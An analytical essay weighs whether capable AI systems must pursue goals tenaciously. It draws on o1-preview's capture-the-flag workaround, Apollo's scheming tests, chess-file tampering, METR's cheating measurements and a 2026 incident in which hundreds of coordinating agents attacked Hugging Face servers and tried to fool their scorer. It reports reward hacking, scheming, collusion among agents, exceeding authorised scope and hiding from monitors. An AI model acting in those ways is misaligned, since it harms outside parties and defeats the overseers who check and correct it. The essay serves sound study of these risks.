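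Yudkowsky concedes that OpenAI could "maybe" train a version of o1 to work hard on straightforward problems and never do anything really weird or creative. He adds that the training might even hold on problems sufficiently like those in the training set, as long as o1 never became smart enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it. So a restrained model of o1's ability would count against his argument only if its developers had trained it just to get hard questions right, and not to be restrained. The attempts in which o1-preview stuck to a failing strategy are not clear examples of such restraint, because the model may not have come up with another strategy.

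Yudkowsky relies on the commercial premise in step 5 to explain why developers would not settle for the restrained version. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. His conclusion also requires only that some superintelligences go hard. He compares this with humanity, which as a whole worked out why the stars burn even though plenty of people were content to live in peasant huts.

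Companies want AIs that can solve hard problems, but it is less obvious that they want AIs that work around every obstacle. A commenter under the essay argued that businesses would much rather buy an AI that explains why a goal can't easily be achieved than one that carries out an ingenious plan nobody asked for. A firm whose software agent takes over a control interface that someone left open by accident has a security problem, even if the agent finishes its task. But after an OpenAI test model hacked into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argued in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls unilaterally. He also said that models pursue their assigned goals by any available means "unless explicitly trained otherwise", an exception that allows for the restrained o1 that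 Yudkowsky partly concedes.

### The book's chapter on wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to o1 a year later in *Learning to Want*, the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter covers how a machine could acquire the ability to want things, whether there is evidence that AIs can, and whether more advanced AIs must. In the book's online supplement, the page *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes o1 as one of the "hard-going tenacious agents" whose profitability a company would not want to harm.

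The chapter uses "want" in Soares's behaviourist sense, meaning to steer reliably toward an outcome despite obstacles. The supplement's *The Road to Wanting* uses a digger wasp to illustrate that wanting in this sense comes in degrees. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported getting her to repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in.

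By this standard, o1-preview resembles the wasp that caught on, because it dropped a failed plan and found one that addressed the actual problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the flexible wasps may have been following reflexes only slightly less rigid than the others'. The same doubt applies to o1-preview, because restarting a failed service is one of the most common routines in computing.

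The word "reliably" is harder to justify. One success in one broken challenge cannot show that a system returns to its target whatever goes wrong, and OpenAI did not report how often o1-preview did anything similar. To establish wanting in the book's sense, a tester would have to break many challenges in different ways and count how often the model still reached the flag. The episode is better evidence that a language model can behave this way at all, something the people Soares was answering in 2023 had not seen.

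### Mowshowitz's stronger claim

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI news, went further than Yudkowsky. In his post on o1, he called OpenAI's report more proof that Yudkowsky-style alignment problems "are here, and inevitable". He thought they arise by default once a model has something resembling a goal and can reason. He said o1 had displayed, among other things, instrumental convergence, deceptive alignment (when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own) and a willingness to break out of a virtual machine.

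The virtual-machine item overstates the flag episode. The model used an open interface, and OpenAI said its infrastructure remained secure. The claim about deception comes from tests by Apollo Research, which studies the risk of deceptive AI. Apollo put o1-preview in toy situations and strongly nudged it to pursue a goal such as maximising economic growth. While working, the model opened a file that revealed its developers wanted something else. In one version, it also found evidence that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers' goals. In the other, it found that it was already deployed, with little oversight.

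In the version of the test where o1-preview was still awaiting deployment, it sometimes chose the option its supposed developers wanted and wrote that this would let it pursue its own goal afterwards. Apollo had not instructed it to deceive anyone. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, of a kind that tends to be legible in its output, but subjectively judged that it could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe.

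A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had read nearly the whole report found no evidence of deceptive alignment in it, and thought the AI had only pursued goals its testers had given it. The commenter also asked how a single report could show that a problem is inevitable. To show that, researchers would need something like an ablation, removing one ingredient at a time to see whether the problem remains. This objection seems decisive against the word "inevitable", because Apollo saw the behaviour only sometimes, in scenarios it had built to bring it out.

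Another commenter pointed out that the "developers" whom o1-preview deceived were characters in a scenario. The actual testers could set its goal in the prompt and read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz replied that people will give AIs goals in this sort of language. He considers a model a schemer if it schemes whenever that serves its effective goal, whether for or against the person instructing it.

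That is a fair warning about how people will use AIs. But it concerns goals set by a prompt, which a system pursues because someone told it to and drops when told otherwise. The flag was also a goal of this kind. Deceptive alignment requires a persistent goal, one that the system keeps across prompts and defends against change. OpenAI's own search for deception found no evidence of such a goal. It had a GPT-4o monitor read 102,443 of o1-preview's chains of thought with the answers they led to. The monitor flagged 0.79% as deceptive, mostly for invented facts or references, and found no case in which the model set out to deceive a user for any reason except to satisfy the request. The monitor was rudimentary and the prompts were synthetic, so this is only weak evidence that o1-preview had no hidden goals. The result is still hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's view that the evidence was "plain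 as day".

### Games that the program has already won

Two commenters under Yudkowsky's essay attacked the Stockfish analogy with programs that play extremely well and are nonetheless rather easygoing:

- *HexHex* plays Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides of the board. Its developers rewarded it for winning and found that it would not hurry to finish a game it was sure to win. When they penalised long routes to victory, the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse.
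- *KataGo* is one of the strongest Go programs. Researchers built an opponent that deliberately left itself with a small territory while KataGo stood to control a much larger one. KataGo judged that it would win whether or not it made another move, so it passed. The opponent passed too, which ended the game, and won through a quirk of the scoring rules.
- *AlphaGo*, in games against itself that the professional player Michael Redmond analysed, might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves to go and then play slack moves until it won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The slack moves never cost it the game.

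AlphaGo's behaviour follows from what it maximises. Suppose one move leads to a win by 2.5 points and another to a win by half a point, and the program estimates a 99.9% chance of winning with either. If it ranks moves by the chance of winning, the two are tied, but if it ranked them by expected margin, it would choose the 2.5-point win. One commenter had heard that Go programs trained on margin are "quite vicious".

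Yudkowsky's remark about pawns does not hold as a general rule about strong players. AlphaGo gave up points in games it was already winning, though nobody had designed it to do so. Whether a program pursues every small gain depends on whether those gains count toward its objective.

The claim about o1 still holds, because o1-preview was not winning. Its target was down, and it had no chance of getting the flag unless it found another way, so none of its extra effort was surplus. A proper counterexample would be a Go program, trained only to win, that resigned games it could still have saved. HexHex and AlphaGo did nothing like that. KataGo did lose a game it could have won, but only because it misjudged its position as safe. Its loss is better evidence that a program can be superhuman in ordinary play and still steer badly in situations its training did not prepare it for. That bears on how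 reliable such steering is, and therefore on the book's definition of wanting.

The examples are a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's use of o1. He wants to show that a superintelligence would take the last 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, which is the kind of surplus that AlphaGo did not pursue. In OpenAI's account, the episode ends when the model reads the flag. It shows that o1-preview worked hard to reach its goal, but not whether an AI keeps taking resources after it has succeeded.

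Yudkowsky hesitates to give his two answers to this because he expects people to misunderstand them. The first is that training will probably give an AI a messy goal with perhaps a hundred parts. At least one part is likely to cover so much of the world that the AI can always do a little better by using a little more energy. This prediction about goals could be true, but o1's behaviour in a hacking exercise does not support it.

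His other answer is that laziness is unstable, because a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get things done is to build a hard-working one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, in the book's supplement, repeats the point. The argument shows that a lazy system isn't necessarily safe. A system that is indifferent between two options may take either, and AlphaGo's slack moves didn't help its opponent. But indifference gives a system no reason to prefer building the harder worker, so the argument establishes a risk without showing that this is what would happen by default.

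### Rewarding a model for giving up

The commenter who raised HexHex and KataGo also made a prediction about models like o1. The commenter thought the phrase "general intelligence at work" stops people from asking how the agent operates. One plausible answer is a loop in which the agent assesses the situation, lists its possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, chooses one or gives up, acts, and compares the result with its expectations. In such a loop, going hard means having a strong bias against giving up when it chooses. An agent could be excellent at assessing and predicting however strong or weak that bias is.

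The commenter therefore expected that developers could collect the runs in which human raters would have preferred the model to stop, and easily train it to give up in similar situations. This would do little harm to its performance elsewhere, and it would generalise. An agent that pursues its objective at all costs would not be much more effective than one that keeps to reasonable costs and unsurprising actions. If that is right, what makes a model capable and what makes it go hard are different things, and step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument fails. (The commenter was not much troubled by the episode itself. Modifying a service and then starting it is a fair move in a capture-the-flag challenge unless the rules forbid it.)

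DeepSeek's scoring rule illustrates how such training could work. Suppose 16 chains attempt a challenge whose target is down, and one gets the flag by a side route while the other 15 report the fault. If only the flag earns a reward, the chain that took the side route gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the reports gets −0.26. If the developers instead reward the reports and give nothing for the flag, the signs reverse, so the scoring rule does not itself favour persistence.

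It is hard to know when to reward a model for stopping. If it cannot tell an impossible challenge from a merely hard one, training it to give up on the first will make it give up on the second, and it will solve fewer problems. How many solvable problems it gives up on will depend on how well it can tell the two apart. The commenter's own example, HexHex, gives a small reason for caution, since its developers tried to change how it played once it was winning and sometimes got a weaker player. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, saying that a propensity for useful work is hard to separate from perseverance, and that this gets harder as the tasks do. They add that when models acted a bit lazy, AI companies retrained them to push harder.

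*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* contains their own forecast for much the same experiment. They imagine a huge international effort to penalise an AI for doing too much, or for persisting with problems that take too much effort. They predict "something like a surface patch", which would not survive once developers pushed the AI to the point where it could cure cancer, or once it began to reflect on and modify itself. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder.

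The two forecasts conflict less than their tone suggests. Both sides accept that OpenAI could train a model of o1's ability to give up on a broken challenge. They disagree about how much ability the model would lose and whether the restraint would carry over to systems far more capable than any that existed in 2024. Researchers can measure the loss of ability in present models, and both sides have cited rule-breaking by o1's successors, but researchers cannot test the forecast about superintelligence this way.

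OpenAI nearly provided an early result in December 2024. In its report on the full version of o1, it wrote that it "did not observe the reward hacking" on cybersecurity tasks that it had seen with o1-preview. OpenAI might have trained the behaviour away within three months, which would favour the commenter. Or the test system might just have worked this time, so that every target started and the model had no broken one to get around. To find out which, OpenAI would have had to break a target on purpose.

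## Rule-breaking by later reasoning models, read both ways

### Cheating at chess

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put language models in a losing chess position against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, where they could also reach the files that recorded the game. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which compares its own experiment with Palisade's, reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited those files in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

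For a proponent, this is the comparison that the o1 flag episode lacked. The models trained to reason through hard problems broke the rules without being prompted to, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's account of training. The behaviour also resembles the Go system he described to Alexander in 2022, which wins more games by means other than playing good Go.

The hint complicates this reading. If the older models cheated as soon as they learned that honest play would fail, they may already have been disposed to cheat but failed to predict that they would lose. A reasoning model can work that out without being told. This explanation would support the part of the argument about choosing actions by their predicted results, but it gives little reason to think that training made the newer models more determined. A hint can also act as permission, in which case the older models may have been more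 reluctant after all. The older and newer models also differ in ways other than reasoning training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

Palisade's design made honesty and success incompatible. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* treats this as the main difference from its own experiment, which did not force the model to choose between them. Palisade's result therefore shows what models do when they cannot win fairly, not how often they cheat when they could win fairly. It also does not refute Ngo's old point about chess, since Stockfish never tampers with the game, yet plays far better than a reasoning model that may tamper in order to win.

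### When cheating counts as ability

METR (2026) came across similar behaviour in June 2026 while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

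METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

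| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

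Soares predicted that success at long tasks would correlate with behaviourist wanting. A proponent can say that Sol fits, because it kept finding ways to a passing result on tasks that take people many hours. But the same runs would then be the evidence for both its ability and its wanting. Sol's tenacity makes it very capable if cheating counts as success, but if cheating counts as failure, much of its measured ability disappears while the tenacity remains. Testing Soares's claim would require a measure of ability on tasks that a model cannot pass by cheating, and a separate measure of how it responds to obstacles.

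Critics can cite the standard estimate for Sol of 11.3 hours, which Transformer puts roughly on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If METR's comparison of cheating rates also covers Opus 4.6, then two models of about the same measured ability cheated at different rates, and something other than ability must account for the difference. This is suggestive at best, because the standard method counts cheating as failure, even on tasks Sol might have solved honestly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that "it's all just general intelligence at work".

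### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark similar to the capture-the-flag challenges it had given o1-preview. In each task, an agent (a model working with tools over many steps) receives software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

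Many of them had no honest way to succeed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and transcripts from the incident.

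On 8 July an agent with one of the impossible tasks found that it could leave messages on an internal service that other agents also used, and asked for ideas. Others soon replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), obtained limited private data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

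Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, but the agents had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They then spent days working on ways to deceive or tamper with the check they expected, and most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

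Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several motives:

- 97 sought the scorer's source code, information about it or direct access to it;
- 89 sought a solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials;
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The investigators used Sol to sort the transcripts and had no time to check the sorting in detail. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture.

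A proponent has much more evidence here than in the o1 episode. That episode was one success at one broken challenge, so it could not show what Soares calls wanting, which is reliably returning to a target. In July 2026 hundreds of agents with different tasks kept working towards a pass for days, and changed their methods whenever one failed. They also recognised that they were breaking the rules. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

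The incident also supports the general claim of instrumental convergence better than the flag episode does, because agents working on different software sought the same credentials and computing resources. But their goals were similar, since all or nearly all of them were trying to pass an ExploitGym task. The support would be stronger if agents with unrelated goals, such as writing poetry or planning holidays, had done the same.

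Critics can blame the benchmark for the rule-breaking. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* adds that OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a commenter called impossibly hard tasks one of the standard ways to produce reward hacking and wanted the benchmark retired. Prompts and impossible tasks explain why the rule-breaking started on ExploitGym, but not why so few agents stopped. An AI that behaves well only when its task is possible would also be a poor worker in most organisations.

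It is also hard to say how common the behaviour was. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, but that share is low mostly because few agents found the message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, but those agents had already gone looking for a way to cheat. The incident is also closer to one large observation than to hundreds of small ones, because the agents did not decide independently. They assigned one another work, shared methods and cited what their peers were doing.

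Some agents did refuse. One recognised the attack as malicious and avoided it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although it had itself found the stolen credentials. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, none of which alerted one.

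### A goal or a habit?

The agents' behaviour could have come from a persistent goal, from pursuing the prompt's goal too far, or from a habit that training had rewarded. These explanations have different implications for the consequentialism argument, because a goal set by the prompt ends when someone changes the prompt.

The prompt certainly created the situation in which the agents broke the rules. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, a commenter wonders whether "rogue agency" is the wrong description, and whether "the system is trying very hard to complete the task". The commenter means this as a simpler explanation, but it is close to what Yudkowsky calls going hard. It also does not quite fit the facts. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. An agent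 too devoted to its instructions would have kept attacking that flaw or reported that the task was impossible. These agents instead abandoned the instructions and tried to get a favorable verdict from a scorer.

That suggests reward played a part. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and had probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to what happened in July. A scoring rule like DeepSeek's reinforces a chain that cheats to reach a passing answer as strongly as one that reaches it honestly, if the scorer does not detect the cheating.

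Rewarding agents for passing their own tasks does not obviously explain why they helped each other. Some ended their own runs, or risked destroying software they needed, to gather information for the rest. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together on shared tasks. A researcher there suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training might also explain why agents accepted assignments from one another. If so, the agents had acquired at least two habits, which together produced behaviour that nobody had rewarded as a whole.

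The sacrifices fit poorly with a simple version of instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will avoid shutdown. A defender can reply that staying in operation matters only as a means to an agent's goals. Several of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One reasoned that its utility might be "already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational. This reasoning is consequentialist in Arbital's sense, even though it led the agent to give up its run.

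Nothing in the record establishes a persistent goal. To look for one, researchers would have to give the same model unrelated tasks, remove the incentive to fool a scorer, and see whether it still gathered credentials or worked for the other agents. The investigators could not query the model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for studies of which motives drive such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

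On the evidence so far, a habit learned from reward and triggered by the impossible tasks explains the most. This supports the second and third steps of the proponents' argument, since neither requires the goal to outlast a prompt. It gives less support to the fourth. The agents did treat rules and other people's property as obstacles, but they were aiming to pass a test, and few showed much interest in the humans who were supposed to be in charge. They tried to conceal their actions mostly to get past automated systems, namely the scorer and the security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about how to deceive people, but warned that their search could have missed better-hidden cases.

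### Who had expected this?

The blogger Scott Alexander thought that anyone who had read the literature on AI risk should have expected something like the incident. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he criticises OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for being surprised by "the world's most predictable thing". He also loosely paraphrases Yudkowsky's general attitude to such events, which is that Yudkowsky has imagined this timeline too often for any of it to affect him. The paraphrase includes no claim about what the incident confirms. Alexander describes a reaction from Soares too, but it was to an open letter on slowing AI development, which Soares considered too little, too late.

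The writer who recommended the investigators' report to LessWrong readers was more careful about what had been foreseen. The writer saw capable agents "backchaining from a not especially interesting goal", deceptively and without regard for what the humans wanted, and said that people had predicted this long ago. But the writer had not predicted details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their runs, or that it would happen in 2026. This seems to fit the 2021–2023 record, which contained predictions of general tendencies but almost no dates.

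Cotra, who took part in the investigation, had expected to find agents stealing answer keys. She was also wrong about the scale, the amount of communication, the willingness to help peers and the efforts to tamper with logs. Measured from the reward hacking known six months earlier, she now considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means that another equal jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. Her forecast depends on such agents caring about hiding from people over a long period, and the July agents mostly did not. She argues that they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is plausible as a claim about their ability, but it doesn't explain why they would try.

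According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite lesson and took the limited damage as a reason for less alarm. Alexander answers that nobody should be reassured when the first symptom of cancer is a mild cough. The analogy works only if we already know that the disease gets worse. Proponents and critics disagree about whether rule-breaking by AI agents will get worse as models improve or whether developers will learn to train it away.

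### Tests without safeguards, and ordinary use

Testers often remove protections to learn what a model can do. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found "19 distinct instances of unsanctioned action" by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had attacked real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no resulting harm. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed this to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective and exploring routes its operators had not foreseen.

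That explanation closely resembles the argument in Yudkowsky's essay. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the classifiers that developers use to block hacking. The two accounts are compatible. AISI had set the agents to work on hacking, but nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and in that sense the attacks were unprompted.

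OpenAI had also run its July evaluations without the safeguards it applies to released products. It later built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness (the software around the model) and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). If this disposition were simply part of being able to solve hard problems, changing the instructions and surrounding software should not make so large a difference.

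A hundredfold reduction still leaves some cases. For example, if one run in ten went wrong without the safeguards, one in a thousand would go wrong with them, and a company that ran a million similar tasks would have about a thousand incidents, though most customers do not ask for anything like ExploitGym. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, a small number next to the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for this one set of evaluations. These incidents show that the behaviour exists outside a single laboratory. Their count cannot be used to work out its rate in ordinary work, because the number of ordinary tasks is missing and people discover only some of the incidents.

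### Has restraint been cheap?

The commenter who raised HexHex and KataGo in 2024 predicted that developers could easily train a model to give up when people would want it to, with little loss of performance, and that this restraint would generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that such training would be only a superficial fix.

OpenAI is now trying the commenter's method. Its response to the July incident includes more graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI calls the lack of a safe way out one of the main causes of the incident. This suggests that developers had not tried very hard to train restraint before, so the persistence of the July agents is weak evidence about whether such training works.

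The best evidence that it does comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's report that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and that Astra never did. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so on this test OpenAI gained restraint without losing ability, as the commenter had forecast.

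But Socket, a software security company, pointed out that in independent tests described in OpenAI's own safety documentation, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

A proponent can read the two results as evidence of a surface patch, since Astra behaved perfectly on its developer's test and misbehaved on someone else's. If its restraint had carried over fully, it would not have attempted these attacks. But the attempts do not show that Astra is less restrained than Sol. To show that, testers would have to compare how often each model attempts an attack, not how often it completes one, because a better hacker completes more of its attempts. If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in a quarter of its attempts and Astra in three quarters, Sol would complete attacks in 10% of runs and Astra in 30%,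 even though they were equally restrained.

OpenAI reported that its wider response to the July incident brought significant costs and delays to its research. By 26 August, it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Part of this effort went into securing its systems, so the delays do not show how much training restraint alone would slow research.

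So the commenter was right that a model can become both more capable and, on at least one test, better behaved. The commenter's "easily" looks doubtful, and Astra's behaviour in the independent tests counts against full generalisation. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast also fits these mixed results, but it was about an AI that could cure cancer or reflect on and modify itself. Tests of Astra are weak evidence about such a system.

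A low rate of rule-breaking would also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Yudkowsky described this pattern to Tallinn in 2021, saying that operators would mistake hidden plotting for success. METR says evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell real restraint from concealment, which an ordinary test before release does not give them.

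## The charge that "consequentialism" covers any capable system

Agents that refuse to give up on a task support the consequentialism argument only if their persistence is the kind of consequentialism that makes an AI dangerous. In 2023, before o1, Christiano disputed that it is, in the comments under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. By Soares's definition, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably brings the outcome about despite obstacles. Christiano thought that ordinary language models already met this definition, and that meeting it was little evidence of danger.

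### Christiano's objection

If someone asked a language model in 2023 how to get X and then described an obstacle, the model suggested a way around it. Connected to tools that carried out its suggestions, it would often get X. By Soares's definition, the model wants X. Yet Soares began his post with the observation that AIs do not seem to want much, and Christiano could not see what that meant if the definition was so easy to meet. He thought people who made this observation had instead noticed that language models showed no preferences about their own training objective, and none that stayed the same over time.

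Christiano thought it mattered who sets the goal. If a model wants X only in the sense that it finds good ways of getting X when asked, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The case for danger depends heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He suggested asking the same system how to maximise something different, Y, to see whether it still pursues X or is just good at working out which actions lead to which results.

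He called Soares's argument "a semantic motte and bailey", a term for making a bold claim (the bailey), retreating to a modest, more easily defended one (the motte) under challenge, and returning to the bold one once the challenger has left. The modest claim here is that an AI that completes long tasks must keep returning to its target. The bold claim is that the AI has aims of its own and will undermine tests and safety measures to protect them. The word "want" fits both, so a reader who accepts the modest claim can easily feel committed to the bold one.

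Soares did keep part of the bold claim separate, and he was less sure of that part. He was nearly certain that success at long tasks is tied to wanting things, but that much confidence is justified only for the modest claim.

His definition covers any system that is reliable at long tasks, and those are the systems people disagree about. But it doesn't cover every capable system. It leaves out a program that repeats a fixed routine, and o1-preview in the attempts where it stuck to a failing strategy.

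Christiano also asked Soares which tasks he thought AIs could not do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AIs had made research ten times faster. He was unimpressed by the example of a long book series with foreshadowing, because a writer can decide what will happen and then mention it earlier.

Christiano still thought AI could be dangerous. He expected a system that earns high reward in many contexts to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it, and he thought this tendency would grow as models became more competent. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this looked like a stronger version of Soares's position. Christiano replied that he saw no compelling argument for singling out long tasks. In his view, every newly trained model provides evidence, whereas Soares could say that the models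 of 2023 were too weak to count.

### Four senses of the word

"Consequentialism" and "wanting" can each mean at least four things. These are easier to tell apart if each has a test that shows when a system lacks it.

| Sense | What the system does | What would show it absent | Where the claims and evidence fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence at means-end reasoning | Works out which actions would bring about a given outcome | Its plans fail as soon as the situation differs from its training | R1-Zero's mathematics; the Countdown models |
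| Tenacity on an assigned task | Keeps returning to the task when something blocks it | It stops or reports a fault, although it knows another route | Soares's definition; Yudkowsky's reading of o1; the models that edited chess files |
| Persistent goal | Pursues the same outcome under unrelated prompts | The pursuit ends when the prompt changes | Mowshowitz's claim of deceptive alignment needs this, but the evidence for it came from goals in prompts |
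| Persistent goal defended against correction | Also acts to stop people from changing the goal | It lets people change the goal when it could have prevented them unobserved | The fourth step of the consequentialism argument, in its strong form; Mowshowitz's claim needs this too |

A system can pursue a goal in every setting without defending that goal against change. A smoker may want cigarettes at home, at work and on holiday, and still gladly take a pill that removed the craving. People could correct an AI like this once they noticed the problem, but an AI that protected its goal would also have a reason to keep them from noticing.

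The July 2026 agents are the hardest to classify. They tried to get a favourable verdict from the scorer, a goal nobody had assigned them, so "tenacity on an assigned task" describes them poorly. But nobody knows whether they would have kept this goal under a prompt unrelated to the benchmark.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the standard stories about scheming AI, gives the fullest account of why competence and tenacity do not imply a persistent goal. It starts with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps away and it walks six steps, "it is trying to reach the lever" predicts its behaviour better than "it takes three steps". If the rat also gets around barriers, it is flexible in pursuing that goal. The essay predicts that developers will build AIs with both properties, because customers want agents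 that can cope when code won't run.

Neither property requires the goal to stay the same from one prompt to the next. In the essay's example, a user asks an AI to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, and it sets reminders and picks a sensible hour. In another session, the same AI competently investigates a scientific question. Its goal about the meeting extends days beyond the conversation but came from the prompt. An AI can therefore work towards distant results without a lasting goal of its own.

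The essay also answers an argument that resembles Wentworth's list of plans. According to this argument, training will probably give an AI a persistent goal, because a great many such goals would lead it to behave well in training, if only to avoid correction. The AI researcher Quintin Pope parodied this by supposing that image generators secretly draw a llama, delete it, and then draw what the user requested. There are many possible ways to do that too, but their number is irrelevant unless there is already some reason to expect a llama. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the same point about persistent goals.

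Competence and tenacity may be hard to separate in practice. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, and compares agents' scores on them with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and scores on three other tests correlated at above 0.8. These preliminary results support the modest part of Soares's claim, but they don't show what the agents would pursue under another prompt.

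### One shop, two instructions

Suppose an agent runs a shop's website, and the owner tells it to sell as much as possible. The agent cuts prices on slow items and advertises the popular ones. When a supplier fails to deliver, it finds another. A month later the owner, who is testing it, tells it to sell as little as possible. The agent now charges £90 for a loaf of bread and removes the best-selling items from the site. When customers start ordering by telephone instead, it changes the recorded message to say that the shop is closed.

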